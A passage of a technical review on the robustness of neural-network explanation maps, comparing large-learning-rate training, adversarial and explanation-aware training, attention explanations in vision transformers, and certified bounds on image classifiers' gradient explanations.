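Another earlier proposal, the cosine criterion of Joo and colleagues, compares gradients at nearby inputs by the angle between them. The cosine is 1 for (3, 4) and (6, 8), and 0.96 for (3, 4) and (4, 3). If the two maps are rescaled to length 1, the distance between them is 2 sin(α/2), where α is the angle. This distance is 0 for the first pair and 0.28 for the second. The change a viewer sees therefore depends on how fast the gradient turns relative to its length, and a short gradient can change direction sharply even where the curvature is low.

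### Raising the learning rate

All these penalties need extra computation. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, preprint, May 2026) proposes training with a much larger learning rate, which does not. It compares seven training regimes on Imagenette, a small ten-class subset of the ImageNet photographs, using ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) and ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer).

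Besides ordinary training and the large learning rate, the regimes were:

- smooth activations from the start of training
- smooth activations swapped in after training
- a penalty on the squared length of the input gradient
- adversarial training
- sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains the network to do well even at the worst nearby setting of its weights

To measure sensitivity, they searched near each image for the change that turned the gradient map the most, with a small penalty for changing the prediction. The score is 2 sin(α/2) minus that penalty, where α is the angle the map turned. It ranges from about 0 for a map that does not turn to 2 for one that reverses. The table gives averages over 500 images.

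| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Smooth activations from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smooth activations after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |
| Gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |
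| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

On ResNet-50, the large learning rate cut sensitivity from 0.61 to 0.10 without adding computation to each training step. The gradient penalty reduced it by about as much but took roughly four times as long to train. The transformer's maps were already steady, so no training regime could improve them much. Using one large rate for the whole transformer also made training unstable, so Mehrpanah and colleagues gave its final classification layer a rate ten times smaller than the rest.

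Swapping the activations after training produced the most stable explanation maps, but ResNet-50 then classified only 10% of images correctly, which is chance for ten classes. An engineer could keep the original model's accuracy by smoothing only the copy used for explanations, but the maps would then come from a network that can no longer recognise the images. Accuracy fell this low at β = 1, close to the value that worked well for repairing explanations of VGG-16, so the safe range of β evidently depends on the network.

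The table doesn't show the usual trade-off between stability and accuracy. The gradient penalty and the large learning rate both beat ordinary training by six or seven points of accuracy on each network, which suggests that ordinary training was a weak baseline. Its learning rate was 0.005 on ResNet-50, against 0.5 for the large-rate version. Mehrpanah and colleagues chose the lower rate so that every competing method would train without diverging, and they stopped training at a set training loss to make the comparison fairer. But a developer who tuned the learning rate for accuracy alone would probably already use a higher rate than 0.005, so their network may already have much of the improvement measured by the drop from 0.61 to 0.10.

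The competing methods were also at a disadvantage. Adversarial training used altered inputs within 0.0001 of the originals, on a scale where pixel values have a standard deviation of 1, so its result of 0.21 is a poor guide to what stronger adversarial training could do. All the competing methods used the low learning rate, so the table can't show whether a penalty adds any benefit at a higher one.

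The attack took only ten steps, compared with hundreds in earlier work. It also followed the second derivative of the log-probability. This avoids replacing ReLU with Softplus during the attack, but in a ReLU network that derivative comes only from the softmax and gives the attacker no information about nearby kinks. A longer attack through a Softplus copy might find larger changes in the ReLU networks' explanations. The choice of test also affected how the training methods compared. On ResNet-50, sharpness-aware minimisation and the large learning rate both scored 0.15 against random noise, but 0.30 and 0.10 respectively against the attack.

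The pattern held only partly on smaller images. On STL-10, the large learning rate cut ResNet-34's sensitivity from 0.27 to 0.16, about the same as sharpness-aware minimisation. On CIFAR-10, it cut ResNet-18's sensitivity from 0.35 to 0.24, while adversarial training reached 0.18 and training with smooth activations from the start reached 0.08. The large rate also made ResNet-18's Integrated Gradients slightly less stable (0.11 to 0.14). The gradient penalty raised ResNet-18's sensitivity to 0.57, from 0.35 with ordinary training. The penalty shortens the gradient without constraining its direction, which may be why it can increase sensitivity.

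### From the learning rate to the input

The learning rate controls how far the weights move at each training step, so it isn't obvious why it should affect how the output curves with the input. Mehrpanah and colleagues combine two earlier results to link them.

The learning rate limits how sharply curved a minimum training can settle in. Suppose the loss is ½hθ², with a single weight θ and curvature h. A training step with learning rate η turns θ into (1 − ηh)θ. If h is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last and training diverges. With η = 0.005, training can settle in a minimum with curvature up to 400, and with η = 0.5 only in one with curvature up to 4. Wu and Su proved an analogous result for real networks with a squared loss, where the total curvature over all the weights can be at most 2/η.

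The second result links weights to inputs. A network's first layer multiplies weights by inputs, so the output's sensitivity to one is tied to its sensitivity to the other. In the one-layer model f(x) = q(w·x), the gradient is q′x with respect to the weights and q′w with respect to the input. The squared length of the input gradient is therefore the squared length of the weight gradient divided by c = ‖x‖²/‖w‖². For deeper networks c becomes a sum over layers and the equality becomes an upper bound. Putting the two results together gives

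input curvature ≤ 2/(ηc)

A hundredfold increase in the learning rate lowers this limit a hundredfold if c stays the same.

The proof assumes that c does not fall as the learning rate rises. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that c rose in a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits, but they didn't check the networks in the table. The proof also assumes a constant learning rate, training close to convergence and a twice-differentiable loss, whereas in the experiments the rate decayed and most of the networks used ReLU. Lowering the limit on curvature doesn't guarantee lower curvature, so the argument relies on earlier work suggesting that the gap between the two narrows as the learning rate grows. The conclusion is about averages, and it may fail for optimisers that adapt the step size for each weight, which many developers use to train transformers.

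The theory also doesn't quite match what the experiment measures. For a squared loss, the "input curvature" in the formula is the squared length of the input gradient. The derivation drops the second derivatives of the class scores, on the grounds that they contribute little once the network is confident. But those derivatives describe how a class score's gradient changes direction at a kink. So the theory mainly explains why a large learning rate should give shorter gradients, whereas the experiment divides out length and measures direction. The drop in sensitivity on ResNet-50 is evidence that directions became steadier too, but the proof doesn't fully account for it.

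Training diverges if the rate is too high, and for ResNet-50 the average sensitivity began to rise again even at rates below that point.

### Why attention maps often don't benefit

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, and each layer updates every patch with a weighted mixture of the others. People often display these attention weights as an explanation. In the usual design, a softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1.

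With two patches and scores s₁ and s₂, the first patch's weight is 1/(1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂))), the same function as the gradient of the smoothed maximum. Multiplying both scores by ten therefore has the same effect as multiplying β by ten, and a small change to the image can then move the weight much further.

Mehrpanah and colleagues describe this using entropy, which is highest when attention is spread evenly and zero when it all falls on one patch. If a layer's entropy can't fall below some minimum, its attention map must stay fairly even, so a higher minimum limits how much an attacker can change the map. A large learning rate increases the weights that produce the attention scores, which lowers the minimum. Their proof puts an upper limit on how far the map can move, but doesn't show that an attacker can move it that far.

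The tests covered five attention explanations of ViT-B/16 on Imagenette. They also included a version of the model that replaces the softmax with an alternative that doesn't force the attention weights to add up to 1. The table gives sensitivity, measured as before but with a longer attack.

| Explanation | Softmax, ordinary rate | Softmax, large rate | Unnormalised, ordinary rate | Unnormalised, large rate |
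|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer's attention | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Average over layers | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Attention rollout | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Attention flow | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Attention combined with gradients | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 1.01 |

(Rollout and flow both trace attention through successive layers.)

With softmax, the large learning rate roughly doubled or tripled the sensitivity of three of the five explanations and reduced it for none. The gradient penalty similarly increased sensitivity. Adversarial training made four of the five slightly more stable and left the fifth unchanged, but the average entropy was then 5.27, the maximum possible to two decimals. At that entropy, attention is spread almost evenly over the image, so it is stable but tells the viewer very little.

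Once the normalisation was removed, the large rate made three of the five explanations more stable, but one clearly less stable. Even the improved score for the last layer's attention, 0.33, is still worse than the ordinary softmax network's, at more than twice its value. The gains appeared with only one of the activation functions that Mehrpanah and colleagues tried, and on STL-10, where training data are scarce, the large rate made most of the unnormalised maps less stable.

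Softmax isn't always an obstacle either. On CIFAR-10, a small softmax transformer's last-layer sensitivity fell from 0.91 to 0.00 with the large rate, although rollout got slightly worse. This doesn't follow from the entropy argument, since the network's average entropy barely changed.

All the networks in the study were trained from scratch. A developer who starts from a pretrained transformer, as the hospital in the earlier example might, can't choose the learning rate used in pretraining and would have to give up the pretrained weights to replace the softmax.

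## Does training on attacked explanations beat ordinary adversarial training?

Curvature penalties smooth a network around every training image, whether or not an attacker could exploit the curvature there. A developer can instead run an attack during training and penalise the damage it does. Ordinary adversarial training does this for predictions, and explanation-aware adversarial training also does it for explanations, which takes several times as much computation.

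The most thorough comparison so far used one small image classifier and one explanation method. Ordinary adversarial training protected the explanations about as well as the specialised versions, and often better. But it greatly reduced accuracy, and one specialised method avoided most of that loss.

### An attack inside every training step

Adversarial training solves one optimisation problem inside another:

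minimise over θ the average of [ max ℓ(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label and ℓ for the training loss. The inner step holds the weights fixed and searches for the altered image with the highest loss. The outer step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that image. The two steps alternate because each change to the weights can make the network vulnerable to a different attack.

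To protect explanations, the developer can change both steps. The inner step looks for the image x̃ that moves the explanation most, and the outer step minimises

ℓ(θ, x̃, y) + λ · D(g(f, x̃), g(f, x))

where D is a distance between explanations and λ sets how much the explanation matters.

The function max(x₁, x₂) shows why the choice of inner step could matter. Suppose the input is (1.00, 0.99), the correct output is 1.00, and the attacker can change each feature by 0.01. To cause a wrong prediction, the attacker can lower both features, giving (0.99, 0.98). The output falls to 0.99, but the gradient is still (1, 0). To cause a misleading explanation, the attacker can instead cross the kink to (0.99, 1.00), which switches the credit to the other feature and leaves the output correct. Ordinary adversarial training would use only the first attack, so one might expect it to leave the explanation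 unprotected.

Explanation-aware adversarial training needs much more computation than ordinary adversarial training. If the explanation is a gradient, the attack step has to differentiate that gradient again with respect to the pixels, and the training step has to differentiate it again with respect to the weights.

### Penalties on Integrated Gradients

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, built their penalty (RAR) from Integrated Gradients. They train on

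ℓ(x, y) + λ · max s(IG(x, x′)) over all x′ near x

IG(x, x′) divides the change in the loss between x and x′ among the input features, and s measures the size of the result. A user sees a slightly different map, which explains a class score rather than the loss and usually starts from a blank image.

Their choice of s connects the method to ordinary adversarial training. The entries of IG(x, x′) add up to ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x), so if s is the plain sum and λ = 1, the expression becomes

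ℓ(x) + max [ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x)] = max ℓ(x′)

which is the ordinary adversarial loss. On this account, ordinary adversarial training already regularises explanations, but weakly, because positive and negative entries cancel. If one feature raises the loss by 0.8 and another lowers it by 0.7, the sum is only 0.1, while the sum of absolute values is 1.5. Chen, Wu and colleagues therefore use absolute values. They prove that the two choices give the same loss for a one-layer network, so the extra penalty can only matter in deeper ones.

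Chen, Wu and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a windflower. After an attack on a normally trained network, the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels overlapped by 0.1% with the original ones. With two versions of the new penalty, the overlap was 58.8% and 60.1%. On four image datasets, they report that their networks' explanations were consistently more stable than those from ordinary adversarial training, while predictions were comparably robust. The penalty was still much larger than the ordinary loss when training stopped, and they suspected that their optimiser had not properly solved the problem.

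*Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian, 2020) uses the same summation property to present its loss as an extension of ordinary adversarial training. *FAR* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2020) generalises the idea to other explanation maps and distances. Setting λ = 0 in the *FAR* loss gives ordinary adversarial training. Using Integrated Gradients with the clean image as the baseline, and adding up absolute values, gives the penalty of Chen, Wu and colleagues.

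### Training without second derivatives

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*, wanted to avoid the cost of differentiating an explanation. They also doubted that the original explanation was a good target, since it may itself be noisy. Their method, ATEX, controls only the network's predictions:

1. Compute a SmoothGrad explanation of the original network f at x.
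2. Move x a short way along that explanation to a point xⁱ.
3. Move xⁱ a short way in a random direction perpendicular to the explanation, to a point xᵖ.
4. Train the new network so that its prediction at xᵖ matches f's prediction at xⁱ.

If the output doesn't change when the input moves perpendicular to the gradient, the gradient has to keep pointing the same way. In the max example, the gradient at (1.00, 0.90) is (1, 0), so ATEX (Adversarial Training on EXplanations) would train the network to keep its output at 1.00 while x₂ varies. If x₂ rises to 1.10, the correct output is 1.10, and the training pulls the network away from that value. This makes the explanation steadier but can reduce accuracy. Despite its name, ATEX isn't adversarial training in the strict sense, because it picks its points at random rather than searching for the worst one.

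Tang and colleagues tested ATEX on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST. Under the strongest untargeted attack on Fashion-MNIST, the rank correlation between the explanation maps before and after the attack was 0.69 with ATEX and 0.54 without it. On MNIST the figures were 0.78 and 0.71. Accuracy on MNIST stayed at about 99%, while on Fashion-MNIST it fell from 88.4% to 87.0% as they trained against larger changes. The comparison network used softplus but had no adversarial training, so these results can't show whether ATEX is better than ordinary adversarial training.

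### Nine defences on one explainer

Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues made that comparison in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training* (2026), a working paper from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. They trained three ResNet-20 models, which are small convolutional networks, to at least 91.57% accuracy on CIFAR-10, then fine-tuned them with nine defences. They used GradCAM to explain the networks' predictions.

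Three of these are standard forms of adversarial training. PGD-AT trains directly on the altered images. TRADES trains on clean images and penalises differences between the predictions for clean and altered ones. MART is similar but gives more weight to images the network gets wrong. Hahnemann and colleagues wrote an explanation-aware version of each, marked with an X. They found that X-PGD-AT is equivalent to the method of Ivankay and colleagues when applied to GradCAM. The other three defences were RAR, ATEX and CRC, the cosine criterion of Joo and colleagues. Hahnemann and colleagues replaced the Integrated Gradients term in RAR with the distance between two GradCAM maps.

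The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range and had one of five goals:

- change the prediction and keep the explanation
- keep the prediction and turn the explanation into a square
- keep the prediction and move the explanation as far as possible
- change the prediction and turn the explanation into a square
- change the prediction and move the explanation as far as possible

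They also included ordinary attacks, which change the prediction and ignore the explanation.

These attackers were strong: they had full access to the defended network, ran 500 steps per image, and retuned their settings for each network in 100 trials. Hahnemann and colleagues also fixed a weakness in the attacks that change both the prediction and the explanation. If the attacker maximises the prediction loss, that loss keeps growing and outweighs the explanation term, so only 23% of explanations turned into the square. When the attacker instead aimed for the wrong class that the network already scored highest, 99% did.

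The study has four measures of distance, each a mean squared difference between two maps:

| Measure | Maps compared | Better for the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Forgeability | Defended network's map of the attacked image, and the attacker's target | High |
| Vulnerability | Defended network's maps of the clean and attacked images | Low |
| Fidelity | Original and defended networks' maps of the clean image | Low |
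| Deviation | Original network's map of the clean image, and defended network's map of the attacked image | Low |

Fidelity here means similarity to the original network's explanations, which is different from faithfulness. Hahnemann and colleagues added it because a network that always gives the same explanation would get a perfect score on the vulnerability measure.

They also report a fooling rate, the share of attacked maps that look like the target. Seven people judged a sample of maps, and the researchers chose the distance cutoff that best matched the majority's judgments. For the square, a map counts towards the rate if its distance from the target is below 0.084.

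The next table covers the attack that leaves the prediction unchanged but turns the explanation into a square. The four methods that train on explanation attacks (the three X versions and RAR) used this one in training.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Fooling rate | Vulnerability | Fidelity | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.9% | 99.8% | 0.163 | 0 | – |
| PGD-AT | 76.1% | 0.3% | 0.014 | 0.044 | 91 |
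| TRADES | 79.8% | 0.3% | 0.013 | 0.036 | 96 |
| MART | 74.6% | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.047 | 95 |
| X-PGD-AT | 71.0% | 99.9% | 0.065 | 0.099 | 607 |
| X-TRADES | 88.1% | 0.2% | 0.011 | 0.045 | 589 |
| X-MART | 83.5% | 69.2% | 0.041 | 0.095 | 606 |
| RAR | 87.1% | 98.3% | 0.079 | 0.093 | 612 |
| ATEX | 87.8% | 30.8% | 0.067 | 0.050 | 757 |
| CRC | 77.2% | 38.4% | 0.059 | 0.108 | 120 |

All three ordinary methods cut the fooling rate from nearly 100% to practically zero, though none of them trained on explanations. When the attacker only wanted to move the map as far as possible, they cut vulnerability from 0.329 to around 0.02, compared with 0.098 for ATEX and 0.294 for RAR. When the attacker also changed the prediction, the square appeared in 22% of maps with ATEX and 31% with CRC, but in at most 0.1% with the ordinary methods.

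Ordinary adversarial training also protected the predictions, which was its original purpose. Under an ordinary attack, networks trained with the three methods classified 41% to 49% of images correctly, compared with about 10% for networks trained with ATEX and CRC and 5% for the undefended network.

Ordinary adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 12 to 17 points, while ATEX lowered it by only about four. Hahnemann and colleagues say that ordinary adversarial training altered the clean explanations only minimally, but its fidelity figures are around three times its vulnerability figures, which means the defence changed the maps more than this attacker could afterwards. The correlation between the original and defended networks' clean maps was 0.71 to 0.78, so a user who compared them would often notice a difference.

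### The exception and the odd failures

X-TRADES is an exception to the main finding. It matched ordinary TRADES against the square attack and had eight points higher clean accuracy. If a developer expects only this attack and can accept six times the training time per epoch, X-TRADES looks like the better choice.

That same X-TRADES network was less robust to other attacks, however. It classified only 10% of images correctly under an ordinary attack, compared with 41% for TRADES. Its vulnerability was also higher when the attacker changed the prediction and moved the explanation as far as possible (0.068 against 0.029). Its extra clean accuracy may come partly from not being trained to resist attacks on predictions. X-TRADES networks trained on such attacks, with or without an explanation target, had clean accuracies of 78% to 82%, much closer to that of TRADES.

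X-PGD-AT and RAR failed almost completely in the table, but only because of the attacks they were trained on. The next table shows how often the same square attack fooled them after they were trained on other attacks.

| Attack used in training | X-PGD-AT | RAR |
|---|---|---|
| Change the prediction, ignore the explanation | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Change the prediction, keep the explanation | 0.0% | 0.2% |
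| Change the prediction, make a square | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Change the prediction, move the explanation | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| Keep the prediction, make a square | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| Keep the prediction, move the explanation | 99.2% | 98.6% |

Both methods worked whenever the training images included attempts to change the prediction, but failed when trained on the kind of attack they were supposed to stop. This is the opposite of what the max example suggests.

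One possible reason is that attacks that preserve the prediction push the image towards its correct label, which makes it easy to classify. Only the explanation penalty then trains the network to resist the attack. If that penalty is hard to optimise, as Chen, Wu and colleagues suspected of theirs, the network may learn little from it. X-TRADES shows that progress is possible. Hahnemann and colleagues report finding no satisfactory settings for the other explanation-aware methods on these attacks, but their search may have missed some.

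Developers also can't know in advance which false explanation an attacker will choose. Hahnemann and colleagues trained models with the four explanation-aware methods against a map that highlights one half of the image, then attacked them with a map that highlights the opposite half. The fooling rate never exceeded 1%. This makes explanation-aware training more practical, but it also removes a possible advantage over ordinary training, which doesn't require a target.

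### What the training costs

The explanation-aware methods took about six times as long per epoch as the ordinary ones. Attacks on predictions stop improving after a few steps, and the ordinary methods used seven. Attacks on explanations needed about 200 steps, each of which computed a GradCAM map and differentiated it. GradCAM is one of the fastest explanation methods, so the gap could be wider for others.

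The gap in training time between ATEX and the ordinary methods is larger than time per epoch suggests, because Hahnemann and colleagues fine-tuned ATEX for 200 epochs, following earlier work, and the ordinary methods for 10. At the speeds in the table, this is about 42 hours for ATEX and 16 minutes for TRADES. The whole study took around 16,320 hours of GPU time, most of it spent retuning the attacks.

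### How far the result reaches

Most of the dedicated defences were designed for explanation methods other than GradCAM, which is one of at least 150 by Hahnemann and colleagues' count. RAR was built for Integrated Gradients and ATEX for the plain gradient. CRC's earlier tests covered several gradient-based methods but not GradCAM. It's not surprising that these defences did worse on GradCAM. Chen, Wu and colleagues had earlier found that their penalty consistently beat ordinary adversarial training, but that was for Integrated Gradients, so both results could be right.

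The tuning was also uneven. The ordinary methods came with settings that researchers had refined for years on this kind of problem. For the explanation-aware methods, Hahnemann and colleagues tried 30 or 60 combinations of settings for three epochs each and trained the best for another three. They reused published settings for ATEX and CRC without tuning them. Such short trials would understate the performance of a method that learns slowly.

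A fairer test would compare the defences at equal clean accuracy. TRADES has a setting that trades robustness for accuracy, so a developer could weaken the defence until the network reached 88% clean accuracy, then check how often the square attack succeeded. Without that comparison, it's hard to say whether ATEX is a worse defence than TRADES or just sacrifices less accuracy and so gains less robustness.

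Hahnemann and colleagues expect their findings to hold for larger networks and datasets, but they tested only ResNet-20 on 32-by-32-pixel images. Based on this result, I would try ordinary adversarial training first, but I would be much more hesitant to abandon the alternatives.

### Why might ordinary training be enough?

Hahnemann and colleagues say that the reasons remain unclear. One candidate is curvature. For a small change δ, the loss on an altered image is approximately

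ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + ∇ℓ · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where H is now the Hessian of the loss. Lowering the highest loss near x therefore tends to reduce both the gradient and the curvature in the directions that an attacker on predictions would use. Mehrpanah and colleagues likewise describe adversarial training as a way of controlling curvature through finite differences.

Tang and colleagues point out that when an attacker takes one step towards a class c, the direction of that step is proportional to the gradient of c's probability, which is also the plain gradient explanation for c. When this gradient changes direction easily, the attacker has many directions to try, and adversarial training has to deal with each of them. In their experiments, adversarial training became more effective after more rounds of ATEX.

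Neither argument covers an attacker who changes the explanation by moving the input in a direction that barely affects the loss, such as from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00) in the max example.

GradCAM may be a special case because it uses the same activations as the prediction. ResNet-20 averages each map in its last convolutional layer over all positions, then takes a weighted sum to get the class score. If GradCAM explains that score, the values in its heat map add up to the score, apart from a constant. An attacker who keeps the score fixed must therefore keep the heat map's total fixed. But the attacker could still move the bright region from one corner to another without changing the total, so this can't be the whole explanation either. Repeating the experiment with plain gradients would help separate these possibilities.

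### Steering the heat map as well as steadying it

A stable heat map may still highlight the background. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, try to control where the map points as well as how much it moves. Their method, EGAT, adds three terms to the ordinary classification loss:

- an adversarial term, which penalises differences between clean and attacked images in both the predictions and the GradCAM maps
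- a guide term, which pulls the GradCAM map towards a reference map of what should matter
- a mixing term, which blends two images of the same class and asks for a correct prediction and a blended explanation

The reference map is a greyscale copy of the image, so nobody has to mark the important regions. However, this makes bright areas count as important. For a black dog on a white floor, it would shift the heat map towards the floor.

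The researchers trained ResNet-50 on eight sets of images, four of ordinary photographs and four from wildlife cameras at different locations. The table compares plain training, EGAT without the guide term, and full EGAT. It reports accuracy under an attack on the prediction. The last three columns show how many percentage points the predicted probability fell when the researchers removed the highest-scoring regions. A larger drop suggests that the heat map found regions the network relied on.

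| Images | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, no guide | Accuracy, full | Drop, plain | Drop, no guide | Drop, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 39% | 97% | 98% | 0.5 | 3 | 10 |
| LabelMe | 4% | 56% | 56% | 14 | 26 | 20 |
| SUN09 | 7% | 55% | 52% | 19 | 23 | 16 |
| VOC2007 | 13% | 48% | 45% | 18 | 25 | 26 |
| Location 38 | 10% | 54% | 55% | 55 | 63 | 63 |
| Location 43 | 16% | 50% | 48% | 56 | 60 | 57 |
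| Location 46 | 4% | 43% | 42% | 43 | 38 | 58 |
| Location 100 | 12% | 62% | 55% | 55 | 60 | 86 |

EGAT greatly improved accuracy under attack, and its clean accuracy stayed close to that of plain training. The adversarial term seems responsible for the robustness, since removing the guide usually left accuracy under attack the same or slightly higher. For the explanations, the guide made the drop clearly larger at two of the wildlife locations but smaller on LabelMe and SUN09.

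Chen, Chen and colleagues also tested whether the network could make its prediction from the highlighted regions alone. By this measure, full EGAT was better than plain training on Caltech101 but worse on the other seven datasets. They suggest that the map sometimes highlights a part of the animal that isn't distinctive, such as a cat's paws.

The comparison does not include ordinary adversarial training, since even the version without the guide penalises changes in the GradCAM map. The RAR penalty, one of the baselines, did much worse under attack, with 2% accuracy on LabelMe, but work by Hahnemann and colleagues suggests that ordinary adversarial training would have been a stronger baseline. Chen, Chen and colleagues argue mathematically that EGAT should cope better than ordinary adversarial training when an image's background changes. Their bound depends on how strongly the network reacts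 to the background and how fast its explanation changes, and they assume that EGAT reduces both.

All the attacks in these experiments tried to change the model's prediction, and none targeted the heat map itself. The paper does show heat maps for three photographs before and after an attack, and EGAT's maps stay on the dog.

A better guide improved accuracy on SUN09 photographs, which the network had not trained on. Accuracy was 39% with greyscale copies as the guide, 45% with regions that people had marked, and 37% with greyscale copies that had heavy noise added.

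## Can the robustness of an explanation be proved?

When an attack on a defended explanation fails, either the defence is sound or the attack was weak. Hahnemann and colleagues raised one attack's success from 23% to 99% by changing a single term in its objective. Results for one explainer also may not hold for another. Ordinary adversarial training protected GradCAM maps in Hahnemann and colleagues' work, but *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) found that it barely protected plain gradient maps on MNIST. After an attack, 58.5% of the pixels in the top quarter stayed there, compared with 57.3% without adversarial training.

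A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change an explanation by more than a stated amount, so it covers even attacks within that limit that nobody has tried yet. Its value depends on how tightly it limits the attacker, which explainer it covers and how much change it allows. Some certificates have a small chance of being wrong because they rely on random samples.

### Carrying intervals through the network

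Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, certify the gradient of a network by replacing each number in the calculation with an interval that must contain it:

1. Give each input value x the interval x ± ε, each weight w the interval w ± γ|w|, or both.
2. Work forwards through the layers to find the smallest and largest value that each neuron can take.
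3. Use these values to bound each neuron's slope. A ReLU has slope 1 if its input must be positive, slope 0 if it must be negative, and otherwise a slope somewhere between 0 and 1.
4. Work backwards, multiplying the intervals, to get a range for each feature's score.

The earlier example, max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), has gradient (s, 1 − s), where s is the slope of the ReLU. At (1.00, 0.90) with ε = 0.02, the ReLU's input lies between 0.98 − 0.92 = 0.06 and 1.02 − 0.88 = 0.14. Since the input is always positive, s = 1 and no attack within the limit can change the explanation. With ε = 0.06, the input lies between −0.02 and 0.22, so s, and therefore each score, can be anything from 0 to 1.

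An attack exists in the second case, since the gradient at (0.94, 0.96) is (0, 1). But because the method bounds each score separately, the ranges also include the explanation (1, 1), which no input produces. This slack builds up from layer to layer. A failure to certify therefore doesn't show that an attack exists.

Changes to the weights work the same way. If the input stays at (1.00, 0.90) and the two weights inside the ReLU can each vary by 2%, the ReLU's input stays positive and the first score lies between 0.98 and 1.02. If they can vary by 10%, the first score can be anything from 0 to 1.1.

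The rule for multiplying intervals also loosens the bounds. If one number lies between 1 and 3 and another between 2 and 4, their product lies between 2 and 12, but the rule gives 0 to 12. Wicker and colleagues describe the rule as exact except when one interval is centred on zero, which this example contradicts. The looser bounds make the certificates weaker than they could be, but the certificates remain valid.

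To rule out a particular false explanation, they find the point within the ranges that is closest to it. Suppose the first score lies between 0.7 and 1.0, the second lies between 0 and 0.3, and the attacker wants (0, 1). The closest possible explanation is (0.7, 0.3), whose mean squared distance from the target is 0.49. An attack that needs a distance below 0.04 must therefore fail. The whole calculation takes about as long as four forward passes.

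The ranges can also serve as a training penalty. With δᵢ as the width of feature i's range, the loss becomes

L₀ + α Σ δᵢ

The penalty is zero only if the gradient is constant throughout the permitted region, so it pushes the network to be linear around each training input. In a two-dimensional example, a strong enough penalty turned the network into a linear classifier.

### What certified training achieved

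Wicker and colleagues tested the penalty on six datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | Predict whether income exceeds $50,000 | None |
| German Credit | Predict credit risk | None |
| MNIST | Recognise digits | About 2% for each 0.01 of ε used in training |
| PneumoniaMNIST | Detect pneumonia in chest X-rays | 3% |
| DermaMNIST | Classify skin conditions | 5% |
| BloodMNIST | Classify blood cells | 20% |

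On one medical dataset, apparently BloodMNIST (though a caption names DermaMNIST), the share of test images with certified explanations rose from 0% to 73%. For the fully connected MNIST networks, they proved that no image could produce any of twenty false explanations, each highlighting a small square near a corner. These proofs cover only the chosen targets, so a square in the middle of the image would need its own proof.

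For the medical images, each pixel value could change by up to 0.025 of the brightness range and each weight by up to 2.5% of its size. An ordinary network trained on PneumoniaMNIST resisted the attacks well, but Wicker and colleagues could not certify its explanations. Either stronger attacks would have worked or the bounds were too loose, and the experiment doesn't show which.

A simpler penalty on gradient length also produced some certificates on MNIST when the attacker was held to a stricter limit of 0.0125, which suggests that shorter gradients make certification easier. On PneumoniaMNIST, certified training for predictions alone narrowed the gradient ranges considerably, but training on the ranges narrowed them about a hundred times further.

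In the two financial datasets, the attacker tried to push gender into the five highest-scoring features. A certificate against this protects a lender from an applicant who wants to make its model look biased, but not applicants from a lender who wants to hide bias. Wicker and colleagues also planted bias in the training labels and found that certified training gave the sensitive feature a larger share of the gradient than other training methods did. They take this as better detection of bias, but the retrained network may also have relied more on that feature.

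The networks were small. The one for medical images had two convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 100 neurons. Wicker and colleagues say the method scales to convolutional networks with over half a million parameters but not to VGG-16, where the slack becomes too large. It also can't handle pooling or batch normalisation, which rules out standard versions of ResNet.

### How random noise gives a guarantee

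Larger networks need a proof that doesn't look inside them. Suppose an explainer gives a pixel a score between 0 and 1, and let p be its average score over many copies of the image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If an attacker moves the image by a distance ρ, the cloud of noisy copies moves by ρ too. When ρ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so the average can't change much. Whatever the network does, the new average is at least

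Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ρ/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The upper limit has a plus sign instead. With ρ = σ/2, a pixel that averages 0.90 can't fall below 0.78, and one that averages 0.40 can't rise above 0.60, so the first must still outrank the second.

Levine and colleagues used this to certify how many of the K highest-scoring pixels stay among the top K. If K is 10 and the 8th-highest-scoring pixel must stay above the 12th, then at least eight of the ten remain in the top ten.

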